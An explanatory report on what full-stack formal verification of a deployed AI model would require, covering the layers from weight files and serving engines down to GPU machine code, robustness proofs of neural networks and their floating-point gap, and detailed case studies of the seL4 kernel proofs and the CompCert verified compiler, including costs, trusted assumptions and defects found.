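# Full-stack verification of AI systems: what would have to be proved beneath a verified model

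## What lies underneath a verified AI model?

Formal verification means specifying precisely what a program or circuit must do, then proving, in mathematics that a computer can check, that it does so for every input the specification covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. Two well-known examples of formally verified software are seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Researchers have also built tools that prove properties of neural networks.

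A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, with constants (the weights) that come from training. Proofs about networks nearly always treat these steps as exact arithmetic on real numbers. The ideal network is the function defined by that exact arithmetic. The deployed network is the function that the software and hardware compute, including the effects of rounding and scheduling. A discrepancy is any difference between the output of the ideal or evaluated model and that of the deployed one. Full-stack verification aims to extend a proof about the ideal network through every layer of software and hardware that helps to run it, so that the conclusion holds for the output a user receives.

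### From the weight file to the chip

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token using weights that reach the server as a file, often in a format called safetensors. According to the Safetensors documentation, the file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the number type, shape and position of each array, and the raw numbers follow. Hugging Face explains in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* that the format is simple because older formats could run malicious code when someone opened them. The number type is a separate layer. A common choice is bfloat16, which stores each number in two bytes and therefore rounds most of them.

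A weight file holds only numbers. The model graph specifies how to use them. Each node in the graph is an operation, such as a matrix product, and each edge carries an array from one operation to the next. A serving engine runs the graph for many users at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the steps in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. The engine converts the prompt into token numbers and puts the request in a queue. At each step, a scheduler picks the requests to process together, and a forward pass (one run of the graph) joins their tokens into a single long sequence, with masks that keep one request from reading another's. The pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine picks a token according to the sampling settings, appends it and starts the next step. The masks, the stored results from earlier tokens and the sampler all affect what the user sees, but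 a theorem about the network's arithmetic may not cover any of them.

Before serving requests, the engine can pass the graph to a graph compiler, such as PyTorch's torch.compile, which rearranges operations and generates code for some of them. The GPU runs inference kernels, programs that each compute one step of the model, such as attention. These are unrelated to operating-system kernels. The vLLM README lists several libraries of kernels written by specialists, including FlashAttention and CUTLASS.

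On NVIDIA hardware, a kernel then passes through two more translations. Finn (2026), in *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, followed a tiny kernel that adds two lists of numbers. One compiler turned it into PTX, NVIDIA's documented intermediate language, and a closed tool called ptxas turned the PTX into machine code for one type of chip. Because PTX describes an imaginary processor, ptxas had to adapt the code to the real one. It fitted about ten virtual registers into seven real ones, merged several address calculations, and wrote waiting times into the instructions. The addition carried a wait of five cycles so that its result would arrive before the next instruction stored it. The machine code is therefore correct only if its timing is correct too, but NVIDIA does not document the layout of the timing fields, which outside experimenters reconstructed.

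The second translation can also happen at run time. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that an application can ship PTX alongside finished machine code, and that the driver compiles the PTX if the machine code is incompatible with the chip. The instructions that execute then depend on which driver the operator installed.

The driver has two parts: a closed-source library, libcuda, which writes launch commands into memory that the GPU reads, and a Linux kernel module, which sets up access to the device. Finn counted 948 calls to the driver's device files from a program that launched one GPU kernel, nearly all of them for one-time setup. NVIDIA publishes the source of its Linux kernel modules, and its newest chips work only with that published version. Those modules depend on a separate processor on the GPU, which runs its own firmware. The chip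 spreads the work over its cores (128 on Finn's card) as the driver directs, and the result passes back up the stack. AMD's chips have a corresponding chain of source language, intermediate language and machine code, shown beside NVIDIA's in slides from ATPESC (2025), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory.

| Layer | Usual supplier | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Model developer | Everything, for open-weight models |
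| Numerical format | Standards bodies and chip makers; the operator chooses | Most definitions |
| Model graph | Model developer, often in PyTorch | Source, for open models |
| Serving engine | Open projects such as vLLM, or a lab's own team | Source of the open projects |
| Graph compiler | PyTorch and similar projects | Source |
| Inference kernels | Specialist libraries, or the graph compiler | Source, in many cases |
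| PTX | NVIDIA defines it; compilers write it | The language manual |
| Machine code | NVIDIA's ptxas | A disassembly, without the compiler's source |
| Driver and firmware | NVIDIA | Source of the kernel modules, not of libcuda |
| Operating system | Linux developers | Source |
| Chip | NVIDIA or a rival, with a contract manufacturer | Manuals, not the circuit design |

### What a robustness proof covers

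When researchers call a network verified, they usually mean that they have proved one property of it, and the commonest is robustness. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the standard definition. A network N is robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, ArgMax(N(x′)) = ArgMax(N(x)).

ArgMax picks the position of the highest score, and that position is the label. In words, no input within distance ε of x gets a different label. One way to prove this is to measure how far the winning label's score leads each other label's score at x, and find a constant L that limits how fast the lead can change as the input moves. If the lead is 3, L is 4 and ε is 0.5, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so the label doesn't change. For a language model that always picks the highest-scoring token, the label would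 be the next token.

The field runs a yearly competition on such problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, for example an image classifier with one picture and one value of ε. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Some tools reported counterexamples whose outputs were missing or did not match those of onnxruntime, an ordinary program for running networks, so the organisers discarded the reported outputs and relied on onnxruntime's to judge the counterexamples.

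*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) compares the two kinds of theorem. Let f be the ideal network, rewritten so that its outputs are the winning label's leads over the other labels. The usual theorem is that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the neighbourhood. Let r be the deployed network in an environment E, which fixes the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. The same input may give different outputs on different runs, so r(x) is a set. A user would want a theorem that z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x), for every x in the neighbourhood that the machine can represent. The first theorem does not imply the second. Szász and colleagues hold that verification methods always aim to prove the first, while Murray recognises a few exceptions and adds one of his own.

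Verification tools assume infinite precision partly to reduce computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a benchmark of neural networks written in plain C, and reports that tools that verify such code scale significantly worse than tools that assume infinite precision. The benchmark's networks are small enough to run on microcontrollers.

Rounding is only part of the gap. Most verifiers read an exported copy of the network, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the unproved step between the original program and that copy the "implementation gap". *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for writing and verifying networks inside a proof assistant, gives examples of errors in this step. An exporter that records a single run can miss branches not taken in that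 run. If the verified network has the wrong padding or attention mask, its certificate is still valid, but for a different calculation from the one intended.

### What it means to prove a program correct

The step that picks the highest score is small enough to show what a proof about a program involves. In C, for an array `a` of `n` whole-number scores, it might read:

```
int best = 0;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
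    if (a[i] > a[best]) best = i;
return best;
```

A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a program must do. Here it could require that, whenever n is at least 1, the result r lies between 0 and n − 1, and a[j] ≤ a[r] for every position j. Ten 32-bit scores have 2³²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test, but a proof by induction on the loop covers them all. At the start, `best` marks the first score, which is the only one examined so far. If `best` marks the largest of the first i scores, then after one more pass it marks the largest of the first i + 1. When the loop ends, it therefore marks the largest of all n. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks every step of such a proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

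If two scores tie for the highest, the specification accepts either position, while the program always returns the earlier one. This difference is acceptable because the program only has to refine the specification, which means that the higher-level description allows every behavior of the lower-level one. Refinement can also link two descriptions further up the stack, such as a model graph and the kernels that execute it.

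The proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the conclusion to hold but that nobody has proved. Here that includes the C compiler, the processor and the proof assistant. The original seL4 proof (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) is similarly explicit about what must be trusted in its proofs of small GPU kernels, which language models helped to write. Readers don't have to trust the language models, but they do have to trust the specifications and preconditions, the formal model of PTX, the code that reads PTX into Lean, Lean's own checker, ptxas and the hardware.

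Such a list should also include assumptions about arithmetic. If the scores above become floating-point numbers, the proof fails, because floating-point formats include a "not a number" value, and every size comparison with it is false. If the first score has this value, the loop never replaces it with a later score.

A specification can also be wrong. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) discusses a key–value store whose requirements did not say that it must store the values clients supply, and whose benchmark used predictable values, so an implementation could pass by regenerating the values instead of storing them. The paper distinguishes a requirement gap, between the written requirements and what people wanted, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. It notes that a machine-checked proof closes neither gap.

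The word "verified" covers properties of very different strength. A program that replaces the whole loop with `return 0;` can never crash or read outside the array, but it picks the wrong token whenever the highest score is not at index 0. It can be proved free of crashes but not functionally correct, which would mean that it does what its full specification requires. SPARK is a programming language with built-in proof tools, and AdaCore's guide to it, *Applying SPARK in Practice*, ranks absence of run-time errors as "Silver" and full functional proof as "Platinum", two levels higher. Silver is still useful because it rules out attacks that use a buffer overflow to seize control of a program. According to *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, NVIDIA is among the companies that prove critical software with SPARK. For any such component, the level of proof matters as much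 as whether it has been proved at all.

### Two ways to trust a compiler

A proof about the loop's C code applies to what the chip runs only if the compiler preserves the code's meaning. For example, if x is an unsigned 32-bit integer, a compiler will often replace the multiplication in `y = x * 2` with `x << 1`, which shifts every bit one place to the left and gives the same result for all 2³² values of x.

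A verified compiler comes with a single proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it accepts and translates. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, an account of CompCert, writes the condition as

for all S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C,

where S is the source program, C is the compiled code and ≈ means that the required behaviour survives. For the example, someone proves once that the shift can stand in for the multiplication, and the proof then covers every program with such a line. The compiler may still refuse a program. Leroy points out that a compiler which refused everything would count as verified, though useless.

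Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and uses a second program, the validator, to check each output. If the compiler turns `x * 2` into `x << 1`, the validator accepts the result only if it can show that the two agree for every x. It would reject `x << 2`. No validator can decide every case, so it will sometimes reject correct code, and according to the Hasp Project's teaching slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, one has to hope this is rare. The validator may also contain bugs. Leroy's answer is to prove the correctness of the validator, which is often smaller than the compiler. An unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

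Outsiders cannot prove the GPU assembler ptxas correct without its source code. They could in principle validate the machine code it produces, but they would first need a formal definition of what that code means, including its timing fields.

To extend a robustness theorem to the tokens a server sends, someone would have to prove that each layer refines the one above it, or state which layers they take on trust. What must be proved about each layer, and how would the proofs fit together? How much work would that be, judging by seL4 and CompCert? What would remain in the trusted base after the last proof? And since nobody is likely to verify every layer at once, in which layers has the running model actually differed from the verified one?

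## What did seL4 prove, what did it cost and what did it leave out?

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems run drivers, file systems and networking in that mode, and contain tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel contains only the mechanisms that cannot work outside it. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the kernel keeps apart from each other. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). It provides threads (streams of instructions that the kernel can run or suspend), separate memory spaces, messages between programs, and little more. To access an object, such as a page of memory, a program needs a capability, which identifies the object and the program's rights over it.

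In July 2009, a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code refines its specification. It was the first such proof for a general-purpose kernel.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each lower level refines the one above it. The system call that changes a thread's priority shows what each level adds.

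The top level is the abstract specification, which defines what every system call does but not how it does it. It covers how arguments are encoded and errors are reported, but leaves many choices open, such as which thread runs next. In the 2009 specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, regardless of priority, or the idle thread, which does nothing.

The middle level, the executable specification, specifies the algorithms. The designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and ran it on simulated hardware. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle. Nobody has to trust the translation, because the proofs concern its output and the Haskell version never runs in the finished system. At this level each priority has its own queue of threads, and the scheduler searches the queues from the highest priority down, so a call that changes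 a waiting thread's priority must also move the thread to another queue.

The bottom level is the C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed. In simplified form, the part that changes a priority is:

```
if (t->queued) {
    remove(t, queue[t->priority]);
    if (runnable(t)) insert(t, queue[new_priority]);
}
t->priority = new_priority;
```

The order of the lines matters. If the last line came first, the code would look for the thread in the wrong queue.

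To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R between the states of two levels. For example, R might link a list in the executable specification to the pointers that represent it in memory. Let σ be a state at the higher level and s a state at the lower one. The team had to show that

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′),

where the arrow means that the kernel can move from one state to the other in a single step. If this holds for every step, the lower level refines the higher one.

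For the priority call, the proof about the C code shows that the pointer operations have the same effect as moving the thread between lists, whichever thread and priority the caller chooses. It also rules out null and misaligned pointers. The proof about the executable specification shows that any thread the queue search then finds is one the abstract scheduler could have picked. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The model lets user programs make any change to the memory they have access to, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

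The theorem about the abstract specification does not show that the kernel respects thread priorities, because a kernel that always ran the idle thread would satisfy the abstract scheduler of 2009. Anyone who needs urgent threads to run first has to rely on the theorem that links the C code to the executable specification.

### Why invariants took most of the effort

An invariant is a statement that is true before and after every system call. The queue search is safe only if every entry in a queue is a real thread and the links between entries are consistent. Any code that writes through a pointer might damage a link, so the team had to prove each invariant for the whole kernel, not just for the code that edits the queues. There were more than 150 invariants. In the proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one, invariants took about 80% of the effort, and comparing the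 two specifications took the rest.

The hardest invariants justify shortcuts. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching all of memory would be slow, so seL4 checks only one thing. It keeps a tree that records which capability derives from which, and looks at whether the capability for the block has any descendants. Klein and colleagues justify the check in these steps:

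1. Every object in use has a capability that points to it.
2. A capability that points to an object inside the block must descend from the block's own capability.
3. If the block's capability has no descendants, then no object in the block is in use.
4. Whenever one object refers to another, the other holds a reference that leads back. An object that is not in use holds no references, so nothing refers to it.

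Several of these steps are invariants themselves, which every other system call has to preserve.

The designers also built the kernel to make such proofs feasible. It runs with interrupts mostly off and checks for them at a few chosen points, so other activity rarely disturbs a half-finished update. Nearly all device drivers run outside it. The C code contains no `goto` statements or calls through function pointers, and never takes the address of a local variable.

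### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, GCC, was correct, although GCC is many times larger than seL4 and probably has bugs. C is also ambiguous in places, so GCC might give a line of code a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof.

On some processors, the developers have since used translation validation to remove the need to trust GCC. For the priority call, the validator must show that the instructions update the queues as the C model predicts. The check depends on a formal model of the processor's instructions and combines two proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, with two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR. In *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the solvers provide less assurance than the proof assistants.

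All these proofs apply to particular builds of the kernel. The table combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. The security column refers to proofs of integrity (programs cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (they cannot learn it without permission).

| Processor | C code refines specification | Security | Machine code matches C |
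|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, running virtual machines | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | None listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | None listed | None listed |

The last entry for RISC-V comes from Heiser (2021), *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. The Foundation's list includes a binary proof for only one 32-bit Arm board. The proofs cover least on 64-bit x86, the type of processor in most servers. The x86 proof also leaves out the "fast path", a shortcut for the most frequent operations.

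Every completed proof is for a single core. Heiser notes that verification of a multicore version is still in progress. In 2026 the company Proofcraft finished the RISC-V functional correctness proof for a version that rations processor time between critical and less critical tasks. The same proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

### What it cost

The 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The other 1,200 lines of C start the kernel when the machine boots. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for each line of C it verified.

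Published totals for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different things:

| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype |
| 11 | The proof work specific to seL4 |
| 20 | The same 11, plus 9 on tools, libraries and frameworks that other projects could reuse |
| 25 | The whole project |

Sources define the largest figure slightly differently. Trustworthy Systems includes design, documentation, coding and verification. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein describes it as the verification effort, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and attributes about 12 person-years to the kernel proof itself. The items in the 2009 paper total almost 23, so the abandoned work probably explains most of the difference.

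Klein and colleagues expected a second, similar kernel to take less work than seL4, at 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. Klein later estimated 8 to 10 person-years for a similar verification by the same team.

Klein also calculated a cost of about $700 per line for the whole project, or under $350 for the kernel proof alone. He compared this with $1,000 per line for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The comparison is rough, as Klein admits, because certification covers different properties. The benchmark is also uncertain, since the 2009 paper quoted it as $10,000 per line.

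Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were slips, such as typos and misreadings of the executable specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with NULL. The earlier proof had already exposed deeper errors and led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half of them related to bugs.

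Changing the kernel after it was verified took more proof work when the change affected more invariants. When the team added a system call that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of capability, for replying to messages, took about a person-year, even though it changed less than 5% of the code. The kernel had to create and delete these capabilities on the fly, which broke invariants about capabilities in general.

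The proofs have grown much faster than the kernel. They reached about 500,000 lines in 2015. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* puts them at nearly a million, and in March 2026 Heiser put them at well over a million. The kernel has grown by a few thousand lines at most, so the increase must come largely from proofs of new properties and proofs for new processors.

### What the proofs assume

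The theorems hold only if several assumptions outside the proofs are true. The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of these assumptions, and some have turned out to be false in places.

The proofs assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct. This code handles entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. The proofs also assume that the kernel saves and restores registers correctly when it switches between threads. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports an error in that switching on Arm builds that run virtual machines, including verified builds. One thread could change the value that another thread later read from the PAR_EL1 register.

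**Caches and address translation.** Processors cache recently used data and address translations. The proofs assume that the kernel manages both caches correctly and that doing so never affects its other behavior. The same release fixed a case on 32-bit Arm where the second assumption was false. The whole system crashed if a program requested cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had this defect, including the verified builds, and the Foundation rated it critical. Triggering it required unusually wide authority, which the standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give to their components.

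The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation. The proofs assume that the kernel's memory behaves in a simple, standard way as long as the kernel meets certain conditions. The team proved that the kernel meets them, but people wrote the list of conditions, and Isabelle cannot check that the list is complete.

The seL4 proofs start from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent state. The 1,200 lines of boot code that bring it there remain unverified, though the team had verified the design of an earlier version.

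seL4's theorems assume that the processor behaves as its formal model predicts. They don't apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory or someone tampers with the chip.

Network cards and GPUs can read and write memory without going through the processor. seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly, since a misdirected write could overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a unit that restricts which memory each device can access, but no verified build of seL4 covers its use. On a server running AI models, the proofs would therefore depend on the GPU and its driver behaving correctly.

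The GCC compiler and the linker remain in the trusted base wherever no binary proof exists. On RISC-V, GCC 14.2 miscompiled `seL4_Yield`, which a program calls to give up its turn on the processor.

The proofs also depend on the logic of Isabelle/HOL and on the program that checks them. The Foundation considers both much less likely to fail than the items above. Only a small part of Isabelle's code has to be correct for its proofs to be trusted, and a separate, simpler program can recheck them.

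### Why timing falls outside the theorem

Functional correctness covers the states the kernel can reach and the results it returns, but not how long anything takes. Suppose a system call takes 200 cycles when a secret bit is 0 and 300 when it is 1, and returns the same result in both cases. The call satisfies its specification either way, but a program with a clock can learn the bit by timing the call.

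Caches create the same problem between programs that never communicate. If one program pushes another's data out of a shared cache, the second program's next accesses take longer, and the delay depends on what the first program did.

Translation validation cannot close this gap, because the formal models of the processors also leave out timing. Heiser points out that an instruction set is deliberately limited to what each instruction does, leaving its speed to the chip maker. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing either, only information that passes through the kernel's stored data.

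Researchers have addressed two timing questions separately. The first is the longest time the kernel can take. The team found upper bounds for an older Arm processor, but the analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser reports that the team has since repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V cores.

Sison (2026) describes work on a proof that the kernel can prevent leaks through timing. The proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, because existing instruction sets don't provide the guarantees it needs.

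### Defects found since 2009

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. It reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the unverified code in verified builds.

The more serious defects have mostly been in features without proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in builds that run virtual machines on several cores. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed another crash in virtual machine support on x86. Version 16.0.0 fixed a vulnerability, also on x86, that let a malicious virtual machine and its manager together run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The vulnerability had been present in three releases.

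Later in 2026, version 17.0.0 fixed further problems in unverified builds, and in parts of verified builds that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of them. Extending the proofs has also exposed bugs. While proving integrity for 64-bit Arm, one researcher found that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer. Another person found the same bug independently.

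In March 2025, commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued about a different kind of defect, a bug that the proof had missed, under the post *The SeL4 Microkernel*. One called it memory corruption inside the kernel, while another said the code had correctly followed a wrong specification.

seL4's records support the second account. The bug affected `PageGetAddress`, a call that returns the physical address of a page of memory. The kernel passes its answer back in registers, one of which, `msgInfo`, describes the message. The release notes for version 13.0.0 record that the kernel was wrongly overwriting `msgInfo` in this call and eight others. Klein (2021), in *aspec*, the note attached to his correction of the specification, explained that the old text "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C". The theorem was true, because the code and the specification agreed,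 but both were wrong. The bug spoiled a reply to the calling program, and these records do not describe any damage to the kernel's own data.

The Foundation's record of no defects is consistent with this bug because only departures from the specification count as defects. The record therefore doesn't assure programmers that they will get the correct reply they expect from reading the manual. Sison writes that a gap remains between what developers would expect from seL4's reference manual and what the proofs establish, and that researchers at the University of New South Wales are working to close it.

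## How far can CompCert's correctness proof be trusted?

seL4's developers check the output of GCC, a compiler that nobody has proved correct. CompCert's developers instead proved most of the compiler itself. CompCert translates C into assembly code for PowerPC, Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors, and the company AbsInt sells it to makers of safety-critical software. According to the CompCert project's news page, AbsInt qualified it in March 2026 for a computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft. It was the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using CompCert.

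### What the theorem covers

Leroy describes a program by its observable behavior. This consists of its inputs and outputs, in order, and how the run ends: the program terminates, continues forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it performs an operation that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. If S ⇓ B means that program S executes with behavior B, the theorem is

for all S, C and B, if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B and B does not go wrong, then C ⇓ B.

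In words, if the compiler accepts a source program and that program doesn't go wrong, the compiled code has the same observable behavior.

The condition that the source program never goes wrong is demanding in C. For example, if a caller sets n to 11 for an array of ten scores, the loop that finds the highest of n scores reads past the end of the array, and the theorem no longer limits what the compiled code may do. Someone therefore has to prove separately that the source program never goes wrong. Any specification they then prove about the source's observable behavior also holds for the compiled code.

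The theorem can't require the source and compiled programs to behave identically in every case. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a good compiler deletes the division, so the source goes wrong but the compiled code doesn't. CompCert treats fewer operations as undefined than the C standard does. For example, signed integer overflow is undefined in the standard but wraps around in CompCert, according to its manual.

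Observable behavior excludes execution time and memory use, so CompCert's theorem, like seL4's, does not rule out timing leaks. It also assumes that memory never runs out.

### Proving a single pass

The verified part of the compiler has 15 passes, with 8 intermediate languages between C and assembly code. Each pass has its own proof, and these proofs combine to give the theorem for the whole chain. Leroy uses register allocation to show how such a proof works.

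Earlier passes give each intermediate result its own temporary variable, and there is no limit on their number. A processor has only a few registers, so the register allocator makes temporaries share them. Here is a short program before and after the pass, with x in register R2 and the other temporaries in R1:

```
a = x + 1          R1 = R2 + 1
b = a * 2          R1 = R1 * 2
c = b + x          R1 = R1 + R2
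```

The proof is a forward simulation. It defines a relation ~ between states of the original program and states of the transformed one, and shows that

if p ~ q and p → p′, then there is a q′ with q → q′ and p′ ~ q′,

where both steps perform the same inputs and outputs. If the two programs start in related states, they stay in related states to the end, so they have the same observable behavior.

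The hard part is choosing the relation. Leroy's relation requires a temporary to equal its assigned register only while the temporary is live, meaning that a later instruction may still read its current value. If x is 5, then after the second line the live temporaries are b and x, and R1 and R2 hold their values, 12 and 5. The temporary a is 6, which doesn't match its register, R1, but no later instruction will read a. Requiring every temporary to match would therefore fail here even though the code is correct. Leroy found that with his relation, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction.

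CompCert's proof works in the opposite direction from seL4's. Klein and colleagues showed that every step of seL4's C code matches a step that the specification allows. Leroy instead uses a forward simulation, which matches each step of the higher-level program to behavior in the lower-level one. That alone would not stop the compiled code from sometimes doing something else. Leroy rules this out by using languages in which a program's inputs fully determine its behavior, so if the compiled code can behave correctly, it must.

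### Checking an algorithm instead of proving it

The allocator also has to decide which temporaries share a register. It builds a graph with a node for each temporary and an edge between any two that must not share, usually because both are live at the same point. It then "colors" the graph, giving each node a register or a place in memory that differs from its neighbors'. Good coloring methods are hard to prove correct. In the 2009 version, Leroy left the coloring program unproved and wrote a small checker in Rocq, with a proof, to test three conditions:

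1. Two temporaries joined by an edge have different locations.
2. No temporary is in a hardware register that it must avoid.
3. Each temporary and its location are of the same type, integer or floating-point.

In the example, an edge joins a and x because the third line uses x. If a bug put both in R1, the first line would overwrite x. The checker would find the clash and compilation would stop. A bug in the coloring program can therefore make CompCert reject a valid program, but it cannot make CompCert produce wrong code.

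The checker would accept the faulty allocation if the graph lacked the edge between a and x, so Leroy also proved that the analysis finds every live temporary and that the graph contains every necessary edge. CompCert 2.0, released in 2013, has a new register allocator that also relies on checking the result afterwards.

### Size, effort and speed

In 2009, Leroy reported that CompCert, which then targeted only PowerPC, had taken 42,000 lines of Rocq and about 3 person-years of work. The compilation algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10% and the proofs 76%. CompCert therefore needed between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler, while seL4 needed about 27 lines of Isabelle proof for each line of C. The comparison is rough because lines of Isabelle, Rocq and C are not equivalent. CompCert's developers also had an advantage because they wrote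 the verified parts as functions in Rocq's own language and could reason about them directly. seL4's developers had to reason about C code that changes memory through pointers.

Code compiled by CompCert is somewhat slower than GCC's. On Leroy's small benchmark suite, it averaged 7% slower than GCC's at optimization level 1 and 12% slower than at level 2. The current CompCert manual reports about 90% of the performance of GCC 11 at level 1 on 64-bit Arm. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* reports that it is 20% slower than GCC's at level 3 on typical embedded processors. The manual adds that performance is lower for programs with many matrix computations, because CompCert has no aggressive loop optimizations. Neural networks consist largely of matrix computations.

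### Random testing

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the final values. A compiler whose checksum differed from the majority's probably had a bug. This works only if each test program has one correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard and any dependence on its 52 kinds of unspecified behavior.

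"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year testing project that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was among them. This function should always return 1, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1 and −1 is less than both:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
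    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

Yang and colleagues found that CompCert 1.6 compiled a signed comparison involving −1 as if it were unsigned. This turned −1 into the largest possible unsigned integer, so the program returned 0 instead of 1. They found six bugs of this kind, all in unverified front-end code, and Leroy then extended the proofs to cover C's rules for converting integers. Two other bugs produced PowerPC instructions with an offset too large for its 16-bit field, such as −44432. CompCert's model of PowerPC had no limit on the offset, so the proof did not rule out these instructions. The assembler rejected them, so no wrong program resulted.

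By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. Yang and colleagues found many bugs in the "middle end" of other compilers, the part that performs most optimizations, but none in CompCert's middle end, which its proofs cover.

Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, later ran two million more random programs through CompCert 2.0 and 2.1, half of them with heavy use of a newly added optimization, and again found no wrong code. GCC and Clang had a single failure between them in the same test with their optimizations turned off. Regehr expected each to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimizations on. CompCert's advantage is therefore that it can optimize without introducing such errors.

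The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point code, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so the six CPU-years of testing provide no evidence about how well CompCert compiles numerical programs.

### Errors outside the proof

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what must be correct for CompCert's theorem to hold in practice. It covers the official version and two variants, one of which, CompCert-KVX, targets a Kalray processor. None of the errors it lists was in a verified part.

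**Reading the source.** The theorem starts from a syntax tree, a data structure that represents the C program. Other software has to build this tree from the text. CompCert has had a verified parser since 2014 and a verified type checker since 2015, but preprocessing and "elaboration", which simplifies the program and adds type information, remain unverified. One error concerned which of two variables a name refers to, as in this variant of Monniaux and Boulmé's example:

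```
char list[] = {5, 6, 7};
int main() {
    char list[] = {5, 6, 7, 8}, copy[sizeof(list)];
    return sizeof(copy);
}
```

In C, the `list` in `sizeof(list)` refers to the four-element array declared just before it, so the program should return 4. CompCert used the global array instead, so the compiled program returned 3. The verified passes had correctly translated a program that had already been misinterpreted. Version 3.17, released in February 2026, still fixed errors of this general kind, including one in the elaboration of `switch` statements (AbsInt, *CompCert 3.17*).

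CompCert's formal definition of C can also be wrong. A bit field is a variable that occupies only some of the bits in a machine word. In version 3.10, if a program wrote to a bit field in an uninitialized word, CompCert's definition treated the new value as undefined, although the C standard defines it. A correctly proved optimization could then have replaced the value with a different one. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimization that did so.

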